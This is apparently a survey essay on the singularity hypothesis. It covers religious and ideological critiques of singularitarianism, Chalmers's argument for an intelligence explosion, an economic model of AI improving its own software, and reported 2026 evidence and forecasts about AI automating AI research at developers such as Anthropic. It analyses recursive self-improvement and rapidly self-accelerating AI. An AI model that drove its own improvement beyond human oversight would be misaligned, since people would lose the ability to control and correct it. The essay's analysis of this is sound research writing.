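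In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, examined where the promises in popular books about robotics and AI came from. He compared the books with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both he found discontent with the present world, hope for a new one and the promise of purified bodies to live there. He also thought these promises helped win the field prestige and money.

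Two chapters of *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013) addressed the question of faith. Diane Proudfoot examined the hope of living on as software. Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argued that neither logical proof nor observation supports belief in the singularity, and that believers are therefore fideists, people who believe on faith. They added that the singularity might happen anyway.

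Hughes draws the most detailed parallel. He argues that most singularitarians have a "Left Behind" expectation that they and other well-connected technical people will merge with superintelligence, while the rest of humanity may not. The roboticist Hans Moravec voiced this explicitly when he warned that humans who stay too long on Earth could be consumed by their faster successors. Hughes reads this as damnation for late adopters. He calls Yudkowsky's institute the "messianic" branch of the movement because its members worked in near-monastic fashion on a machine that would save humanity from other machines, an idea he considered magical thinking.

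Hughes found a list of answers to the charge that Singularitarianism is a faith on Wikipedia, and presumed that a Singularitarian had written it. According to the list, the singularity would be a natural event with human causes, its outcome is uncertain and depends on what people do, insiders get no privileges, and nobody takes revenge on unbelievers. Some of these answers fit the movement's documents better than others. Yudkowsky's principle of Globalism rules out privileges for insiders, though that might not reassure the late adopters Moravec described. Yudkowsky and Worley contradicted each other on whether the singularity depends on what people do.

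Yudkowsky's Principles contain evidence both for and against calling Singularitarianism a faith. The principle he named Apotheosis, which means becoming a god, offers endless growth for everyone and is probably as close as a secular document gets to promising heaven. But he also insists that the Singularity is a natural event and concedes that the hope may prove unattainable. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* is similarly mixed, with a picture of him as a street prophet of the end times alongside hundreds of pages about computing.

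The Mormon Transhumanist Association sees the parallels as a point in the singularity's favour. Its members compare the singularity to the Millennium, and longer lives and altered bodies to resurrection and transfiguration. They regard technology as one way people may help fulfil the prophecy. But most transhumanists are not religious. Hughes reports a survey of the World Transhumanist Association in which about two thirds of members were atheists, agnostics or otherwise secular, and more than nine in ten expected progress to come from human effort rather than divine intervention.

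Hughes himself is a transhumanist, and he doesn't think that religious ancestry discredits an idea. He traces the same hopes through the Enlightenment, when Condorcet and Benjamin Franklin expected people to conquer disease and eventually death. In 1626 Francis Bacon imagined scientists who could prolong life and transplant one species into another. Such transplants sounded like magic for more than three centuries, until geneticists began moving genes between species. A good part of modern medicine also descends from millennial hopes, so that descent isn't enough to refute a belief.

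### One ideology, or a sales pitch

In a paper circulated in 2023 and published in 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres treat singularitarianism as part of a bundle of seven movements, called TESCREAL after the movements' initials: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope to spread minds through the universe, the rationalists are the community around LessWrong, and longtermists give great weight to the far future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded, says that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI are rooted in Anglo-American eugenics. Gebru and Torres also argue that the bundle lets its followers use the threat of extinction to justify expensive or harmful projects.

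The movements share people and money. Yudkowsky was involved with both the Extropians and LessWrong, and Bostrom with both transhumanism and longtermism. Thiel helped to fund the singularitarians. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a prominent eugenicist.

That is good evidence of a common history but weaker evidence of a common ideology, because people in the bundle want incompatible things. Some are building superintelligence as fast as they can, and others want governments to stop them. Hughes belongs to the bundle and has spent years opposing its libertarians. In 2023 he and Eli Sennesh replied to Gebru and Torres that the theory resembled a conspiracy theory and overlooked the left-wing part of the tradition. In 2024 Ozy Brennan similarly complained in the magazine *Asterisk* that the theory treats quite different philosophies as a single movement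 and takes thought experiments out of context.

Hughes had already answered the charge of eugenics in 2012. He wrote that almost all transhumanists oppose any interference with people's freedom to have children, and regard selective breeding as a foolish distraction from genetic therapies that could be available to everyone. He named the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who rejected the pseudo-science and authoritarianism of eugenics, as a better intellectual ancestor than the eugenicists. This answers the charge of coercion, but it doesn't fully answer a critic who thinks the real fault of eugenics was ranking people by their abilities, which requires no coercion.

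The charge fits singularitarianism less well than it fits transhumanism. The central argument about superintelligence comes from Turing and Good, who were writing about machines, and a person can accept it without wanting to improve human beings. Yudkowsky's plan for coherent extrapolated volition would also have counted everybody's wishes, whatever their abilities. The criticism is more useful as a question about power. When a company says it is building AGI for the benefit of humanity, it is reasonable to ask who decided what the benefit would be.

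A related explanation emphasizes business more than ideas. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes technology's "prophets" as people who call superintelligence inevitable and themselves the only ones able to make it safe. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, compare writers on AGI to alchemists who expect one substance to dissolve every human institution and leave only progress. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, thinks panic about rogue minds and utopian hype both come from bad metaphors, which then mislead lawmakers. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* adds that the industry has promoted the myth of its own genius so successfully that it now seems to believe it.

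Companies do gain from the impression that their products are almost too powerful to sell. But Turing and Good had no products, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak more freely about the danger. Not all executives call superintelligence inevitable, either. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote in late 2026 that superintelligence was arriving, but also asked his industry to rethink the assumption that it was inevitable. Nothing a believer does could count against the commercial explanation if it treats those who profit as selling something and those who give up the profit as having fallen for the sales pitch.

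### What an explanation of the belief can show

Even if singularitarians hold their belief because it consoles them, it may still be true, just as a patient may badly hope that a tumour is benign and often be right.

But their reasons for believing do affect how much weight other people should give their opinion. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance of superintelligence within thirty years, and then learns that an AI researcher believes it is coming. If researchers would believe this 80% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, she should raise her estimate to about 31%. But if the idea is so attractive that researchers would believe it 60% of the time even when it was false, she should raise her estimate from 10% to only about 13%. The idea's attraction makes the researcher's opinion much weaker evidence, but it gives her no reason to go below 10%. For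 that she would need evidence about AI itself, such as Narayanan and Kapoor try to provide.

She also has good reason to ask for stronger evidence, because people check a welcome conclusion less carefully. While Yudkowsky hoped that superintelligence would save his grandparents, for example, he never seriously believed that his plan could contain a fundamental mistake. But he later gave up that consoling belief for a terrifying one. Consolation explains Apotheosis much better than it explains *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, although even a terrible belief can flatter a person if it makes his own work the most important in history.

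The belief's resemblance to prophecy is also a reason for initial scepticism, since prophets of a great change that will soon overtake everyone have a poor record. But someone who warned in January 2020 that a virus would soon disrupt nearly everyone's life would have sounded much like those prophets, and would have been right. Unlike a prophet, virologists could support the warning with evidence of how quickly the virus was spreading.

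Naming a date is not enough to distinguish a forecast from a faith. The followers of the preacher William Miller expected Christ to return in 1844, a prediction as testable as any of Kurzweil's. When nothing happened, some gave up the belief and others reinterpreted the prophecy. Singularitarians have seen some early dates pass, and how they respond to the later ones will be better evidence of whether they hold a faith than their vocabulary is.

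Bringsjord and his colleagues make a stronger case than the other critics because they ask whether the arguments for the singularity are sound, rather than what believers get out of them. Anyone can assess Good's argument for an intelligence explosion without knowing what he hoped for or who might make money from it.

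## Whether AI that improves AI would cause an intelligence explosion

Good gave his argument for an intelligence explosion in a few lines. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, expanded it into three premises, which makes it easier to see where it could fail:

1. There will be AI, meaning machine intelligence at the human level.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+, which is more intelligent than any human.
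3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, which is a superintelligence.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning unless something such as a war or a successful ban intervenes. Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step, so his argument is about whether each step leads to the next and has little to do with dates.

He supports the first premise by pointing out that the brain is a physical system that people could in principle copy, and that evolution produced intelligence without understanding anything. The second premise is plausible because engineers can usually improve a method that works, and it would be a strange coincidence if the best possible learning algorithm were exactly as capable as a human.

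The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Prinz (2012) restates the case for it as an induction: if intelligence of some degree *n* exists, we can expect intelligence of degree *n* + 1 eventually, and this seems true for any *n*. But endless improvements may add up to little. If the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before, the improvements never end, but no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

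To rule this out, Chalmers needs what he calls a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence must bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A designer that is 10% better must be able to produce a successor another 10% better, and so on. Chalmers thought denying this was perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument. Two years later, he was mildly disappointed that none of the two dozen or more commentators on the paper had tried it.

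The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk. In his account for IEET, a transhumanist institute, he objected that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ and AI++. It is hard to say what 10% more intelligence would be. Economists who study intelligence explosions now mostly avoid this problem by measuring something else.

### A model of the loop

Let A be the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, a developer can train an equally capable model with half as many calculations, or run twice as many copies of a model on the same chips. Let L be the amount of research effort. A standard equation from the economics of innovation then gives the speed of progress:

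dA/dt = A^(1−β) × L^λ

The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.8, doubling their number raises output by about 74%, perhaps because some duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. A higher β means it takes more effort to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate.

While people do the research, L grows only as fast as developers can hire. If AI does all of it, L rises with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting L proportional to A into the equation gives a growth rate of

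(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. Everything now turns on r = λ/β, which is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles, over the long run, for each doubling of research effort. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls. This is close to Chalmers's proportionality thesis, but in a form that someone could measure.

The table shows how much more efficient the software would become for three values of r, assuming β = 1 and a first doubling that takes four months.

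| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Gain after 12 months | Gain after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 6-fold | 24-fold |
| 1 | The same | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 12-fold | 1,800-fold |

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into about 31 months. That can't happen, so progress must hit some limit first. The model gives only the speed of progress until then.

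In the table, an explosion and a gradual slowdown differ by only a factor of two after one year, which would be hard to detect in noisy data. After two years they differ by a factor of about 75.

The calculation also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump when AI takes over the research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could do the work of at least two million such researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Suppose full automation suddenly raised research effort only tenfold. With r and λ both at 0.8, progress would immediately become about six times faster. It would then slow down, but would return to its original pace only after efficiency had risen ten-thousandfold. That improvement would take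 less than two years, compared with more than four at today's pace.

Whether to call that an intelligence explosion depends on the definition. Chan and colleagues mean any AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, so a large enough jump would count even if r were below 1. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which no real system could do. They focus more on "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps getting faster without any outside increase in staff or computing power. In the simple model, this happens when r is above 1.

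### What the estimates of r are worth

The best-known estimates are Ho and Whitfill's from 2025, as reported by Chan and colleagues. Ho and Whitfill looked at the history of three subfields of AI and got central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2), and two of them include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that nothing else slows progress. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the doubling time starts at four and a half months, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

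The value of λ in this average is suspicious. It implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6, although researchers normally get in one another's way. One explanation is that something else was growing along with the number of researchers and they got the credit for it. Computing power is the obvious candidate, since developers were buying far more of it throughout the period. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be just under 1. (Both numbers come from the same data, so a better estimate would probably change β too.)

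Chan and colleagues recognise this problem, but note that the estimates could also err the other way because they mostly leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers, which could skew the results in either direction. Economists have tested equations of this kind on industries that grow by a few per cent a year, so nobody knows whether they hold at growth rates hundreds of times higher.

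It is also unclear what A measures, because running more copies of the same researcher is different from building a better one. A million mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one brilliant researcher would. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates two effects of better software, which lets each chip do more research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Existing estimates of r use training efficiency, which doesn't convert neatly into either effect.

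The evidence therefore makes an r above 1 quite possible, but it is far too weak on its own to make it likely. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that 23 of 25 AI experts in one survey said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, which doesn't mean they thought it was likely.

### Software, chip design and chip production

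The research group Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. In the first, AI improves its own software. In the second, AI designs better chips, which then run better AI. In the third, AI and robots build and operate the factories that make the chips.

The software loop is the fastest, because a developer can put a new model to work on research almost as soon as it is ready. A better chip design has no effect until the chips have been made and installed, and building more factories takes years. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concentrates on the software loop, as do Chan and colleagues.

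If software progress stalled for lack of computing power, the slower loops could restart it by supplying more and better chips. Cunningham and colleagues add an economic loop that already exists, in which better AI earns more revenue and the developer spends it on chips and data.

Several weak loops can together sustain an acceleration that none could sustain alone. In one model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, this happens when the strengths of the software and economic loops add up to more than 1. A software loop of 0.7 would not sustain an acceleration by itself, but adding economic loops of 0.4 would bring the total to 1.1. An r below 1 therefore rules out only an explosion driven by software alone. The combined acceleration would have to wait for chips, however, so it would probably take years rather than weeks.

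### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), a working paper later published in *Philosophical Studies*, Thorstad argues that the hypothesis rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. He thinks neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has given good enough reasons to accept them. Three of his objections apply directly to the model.

**Good ideas get harder to find.** In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. Thorstad sees no reason to expect AI to be different.

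This is good evidence that β is above zero, but the model already includes that. In the example with r = 1.2, β is 1, so a research staff of constant size would make slower and slower percentage gains. Progress speeds up anyway because the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the work. The objection rules out self-sustaining acceleration only if difficulty grows faster than the workforce. It did in many older industries, but their products, such as better varieties of wheat, did not do the research.

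**Some steps will hold up the rest.** If AI did 90% of research work instantly but people took as long as before to do the other 10%, research would speed up tenfold but no further. The remaining tasks might include choosing which questions are worth asking, since a model may lack the taste to do this.

The reply is that the share of work left to people can keep shrinking. If people do only 1% of it, the maximum speed-up is a hundredfold. Davidson and three colleagues found that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle produce explosive growth despite such bottlenecks. But nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate, or for how long.

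Training time is another bottleneck, since a large run can take three months or more. With r = 1.2, the length of a doubling falls from four months to one after ten doublings, so a developer would need to fit several doublings into a single run. Developers can partly get around this by improving a model after its main training, or by finding faster ways to train equally good models. Chan and colleagues don't know how much either method can help.

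Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, since no software can extract unlimited performance from a chip. The dispute is about how far away that limit is. If software could become only ten times more efficient, an explosion would end before achieving much. A thousandfold improvement requires ten doublings, which would take about 23 months at r = 1.2.

Some parts of AI software have less room for improvement than others. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most double in speed. But they report that algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 in seven years. They expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves the parts it is good at improving, and then progress stalls until it can help with the others.

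Thorstad's objections are strong against an explosion that goes on indefinitely, which hardly anyone now defends, but weaker against one that lasts for ten doublings.

### Whether computing power caps the gain

The most debated bottleneck is computing power for experiments. Researchers test ideas by training models, which requires chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments, and only about 10% into the final training of models. If progress needs more experiments, large numbers of automated researchers could spend most of their time waiting for chips.

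In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far researchers can replace computing power, a quantity called the elasticity of substitution, or σ. When σ is high, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. When σ is near zero, extra thinking can't compensate, and a laboratory with enough chips for ten large experiments a year would run ten whether it had a thousand researchers or a million.

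Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two economic models. In their baseline, research labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so AI could plausibly go on improving itself without more chips. The second model assumes that experiments at the scale of the best current AI models get bigger as those models do. In that case, labour can barely replace computing power (the elasticity of substitution, σ, is about zero), and extra research labour alone would not produce an explosion. They acknowledge that they had limited data, especially on wages and computing power.

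Better software lets researchers run a given experiment with less computing power, but it also makes the best models better for the same amount of computing power. A test that is informative only at full scale will therefore still take the same share of the laboratory's chips.

A stronger reply is that researchers may not need to test everything at full scale. They already use patterns in small experiments to predict how large models will perform, and AI might learn to do this better. AI might also choose better experiments. Suppose that one large experiment in ten now leads to an improvement. If AI could choose only experiments that succeed, progress would be ten times faster with the same chips, but this speed-up would happen only once because the success rate could not rise any further. The case for an explosion therefore depends more on small-scale testing than on good judgement.

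Some software improvements also work much better on large models than on small ones. The transformer, for example, brings large gains when a developer has plenty of computing power and relatively small ones otherwise. If most improvements are like this, better algorithms will stop bringing large gains once developers stop adding chips, however quickly AI invents them. Past estimates of r would also be too high, since they come from a time when the number of chips was growing fast.

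Developers could settle much of this dispute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing the results. This would be expensive, so they also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

Data could run short too. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have worked around this by training models on their own attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check. AI research has many such problems, so it may be less short of data than biology, where checking an answer can take months in a laboratory.

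### How much AI research AI does now

Developers began publishing figures on this in 2026, and most of them measure how much AI does and not how much difference it makes.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to having AI write entire files. By May 2026, its model Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. Each engineer was contributing about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. But a programmer with an AI assistant may produce eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a chart that Willison reproduced. This spending shows how useful researchers expect AI to be,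 but it doesn't measure what they achieve with it.

Anthropic's measure of AI-led research comes closer. Anthropic rates how independently Claude carries out each piece of research and development, then calculates the share that Claude completes with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from about 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. People still supervise this work and decide what it is for, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. The share is also weak evidence about speed, because the other 74% may include the tasks that limit the overall pace.

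Claude has also become better at some of the judgements that research requires. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison in which the company's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. But OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (October 2026) that no system whose details developers have disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its successor.

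### Has progress sped up?

If AI is making a large difference to AI research, AI should be improving faster. Anthropic has a safety threshold for this acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is plausibly the cause. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its models had not reached the threshold.

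METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then spent eleven weeks at the company examining internal data and interviewing staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's separate review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

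METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

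The result depends heavily on models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that there was one jump, with Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. The internal models make that argument much harder to defend.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. METR is confident that the cause was not faster growth in computing power for training, but it is much less sure of the 80%. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) cautions that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It adds that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration.

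METR gave little weight to staff's estimates of their own productivity. In informal polls, users of the best internal model reported being about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Even if each employee did work twelve times as fast, the company's progress would speed up by less than that if they were all waiting for the same chips.

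Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish answered that the missing details could help other developers go faster, which is a sensible reason to withhold them. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

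On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day the company announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes its explanation that it based this on what it expects "from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of an essay Amodei published on 30 November, reports his view that today's AI cannot build its successor without people but may soon be able to.

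### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A doubling of the pace would not show that r is above 1, because a new tool can make researchers twice as fast and then leave them at that speed for years. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if each improvement brings the next one sooner without additional people or chips, and Anthropic was adding both.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close developers are to a self-sustaining loop of AI improving AI. In past data, a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by one point when its software becomes about 15% more efficient. They also assume that efficiency grows in proportion to research effort, since both have roughly tripled each year. The loop would therefore sustain itself only if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive, so that the next point comes at least as quickly.

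They compare this with Anthropic's progress since it introduced Claude Code, its programming tool, in February 2025. The company's models had gained 16 points, and its engineers said that Claude now made them four times as productive. That works out at 9% a point, well short of 15%.

The fourfold figure is very probably too high. If the true gain was 1.5-fold, each point brought only about 2.5%, a sixth of what the loop would need. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam is also sceptical about recursive self-improvement.

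But an average over 16 points would not show a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain in productivity had come from the last eight points, the recent return would be about 19% a point, above the threshold. This is an extreme case, but Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run its own coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Chan and colleagues likewise judge that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough for an explosion but is probably getting close. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose employers gain if investors believe an explosion is getting close.

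METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the following twelve months. It has little confidence in this finding, and its view changed several times during the investigation. The public version leaves out the analysis behind this finding.

Even a self-sustaining loop might not lead to superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that speed up AI research from the broad ones that matter elsewhere. AI could become extremely good at writing efficient code and solving mathematical problems, where a computer can check the answer immediately, while improving slowly at work that has no quick test. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near future than a broad one. A narrow acceleration could still become broad if AI discovered how to learn from far fewer examples, because it would then no longer need thousands of quick tests to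 learn a job.

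## Whether superintelligence is likely within decades

Superintelligence might come soon after AI learned to do AI research, if each improvement in AI then sped up the next. But most published forecasts are for an earlier milestone, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), and people often repeat those dates as if they were for superintelligence. The singularitarian claim about timing needs evidence about both when AGI will come and how long superintelligence would take to follow.

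### Four events that forecasts run together

AGI is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. Automating AI research requires less breadth, because a system could replace every researcher at an AI company without being able to practice law well. A superintelligence must be far more capable than AGI. A singularity also requires drastic change in the world, which could take years longer if factories, laws and habits are slow to adapt.

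The events needn't come in a fixed order. Developers may automate AI research before they have AGI, since a computer can check much of that work immediately. Superintelligence might also arrive before machines can do every human job, because robots might still be unable to do physical work such as repairing a sink.

The early writers hardly separated the arrival of human-level AI from that of superintelligence. Vinge wrote that if people could make a machine equivalent to a human, there was "little doubt" that they could make a more intelligent one shortly afterwards, so for him a date for human-level AI was almost a date for the singularity.

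Researchers give different answers when asked separately about AGI and superintelligence. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in early October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. About 22% thought AGI already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. Only 6% thought superintelligence existed, while 21% expected it in six to ten years and 13% thought it might take more than 25. The sample is small, and the 6% figure suggests that some people read the question loosely, but the gap between the two sets of answers is large.

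Older surveys found a gap too. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, report a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving between about 2040 and 2050, and respondents expected superintelligence less than thirty years after that. By those estimates, superintelligence might not arrive until the 2070s.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey that asked 352 researchers about the effects of machines that outperform people at every task. The median respondent saw a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of such machines, and an 80% chance within thirty years. Only 29% of respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely to be broadly correct, while half thought it unlikely.

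Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2040 and that, if it does, superintelligence has a 50% chance of following by 2050. The chance of both is 30%. Their overall estimate for superintelligence by 2050 should be somewhat higher, because AGI could also arrive in the 2040s and superintelligence could follow quickly. But they can still consistently think AGI is likely by 2040 without thinking superintelligence is likely by 2050.

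### Dates that have already come due

I. J. Good predicted that, more probably than not, an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. None was. One miss can't refute a forecast that allowed for being wrong, but in 2000 nobody had anything close to such a machine.

In March 1993, Vinge gave his forecast thirty years, which ran out in 2023. He also gave a fixed range, 2005 to 2030, which has four years left. He added it because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making claims like this for thirty years.

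Vinge's range fitted what some specialists then believed about computers. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants thought that hardware was ten to forty years from matching the power of the human brain, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge expected many false starts in developing the software even after that.

The singularitarians in Worley's FAQ all predicted dates before about 2030, and some believed that the hardware of the time was already good enough and only the software was missing. Worley thought that by 2040 at the latest, computers would be fast enough for a last resort, which was to try out programs by something like artificial evolution until one worked.

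Some people who expect a singularity by 2030 believe that if it doesn't happen, an existential disaster will probably have prevented it. This belief makes their prediction easier to test, even though it seems to protect it from failure. If people are alive and well in 2031, with no singularity and no catastrophe to explain its absence, those who held this view will have been wrong. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is 2029, so his prediction can be tested at almost the same time.

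Platt's complaint applies to anyone who predicts superintelligence "within decades" without giving a date. A forecast of "within thirty years" made in 2000 meant by 2030, while the same forecast made today means by 2056, so a person can repeat it for a lifetime without being proved wrong.

Sceptics have also set dates that look doubtful. In 2021 the investor Kai-Fu Lee listed creativity, empathy and dexterity as abilities that AI would probably still struggle to master in 2041. He included strategic planning under creativity, and within five years AI systems were planning and finishing software tasks that take skilled people many hours. His prediction about dexterity may hold for longer. David Wood disputed all three predictions at the time, in Transpolitica's *The question of urgency*.

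Wood gives a good reason not to estimate when AGI will arrive by counting the human abilities AI still lacks. Suppose everyone agrees that seven are missing, and researchers have a promising idea for supplying one. The idea may fail because the ability is harder to supply than it looked. It may work and leave six. Or it may supply several at once, because the abilities depended on one another in a way nobody had noticed. Wood concludes that nobody can rule out AGI by 2030, though he finds some time before 2050 more credible.

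He compares the forecaster to Columbus, who thought Japan was about 3,700 kilometres from the Canary Islands when the accepted figure was nearer 20,000. Columbus reached land anyway because the Americas lay in between. If a forecaster is equally wrong about the route to AGI, developers could get there early or not at all.

Expertise in AI doesn't seem to help much in predicting dates decades ahead. According to Breezyscroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, a 2012 study, evidently the one by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, found that experts' long-term predictions about AI were no more accurate than non-experts'. Nobody has been able to practice predicting AGI the way weather forecasters practice, by finding out every day whether they were right. AI researchers may still know much more than other people about what the next model will do.

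### What today's forecasters are forecasting

Four groups of forecasters supply most of the dates that people now quote.

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. It collected answers for its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, received replies from about 10%, and analysed 1,580 responses.

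The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains. It also surveys superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting ordinary events. In June 2026 it published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on answers from April and May.

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast. About 1,800 to 1,900 people had answered each of its main questions about AGI by late July 2026.

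The AI Futures Project, the small group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, works from a mathematical model and publishes revisions every few months. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) is the latest.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even chance by 2042 |
| AI Impacts | Machines could take over every occupation | Even chance by 2098 |
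| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, even chance by 2050 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
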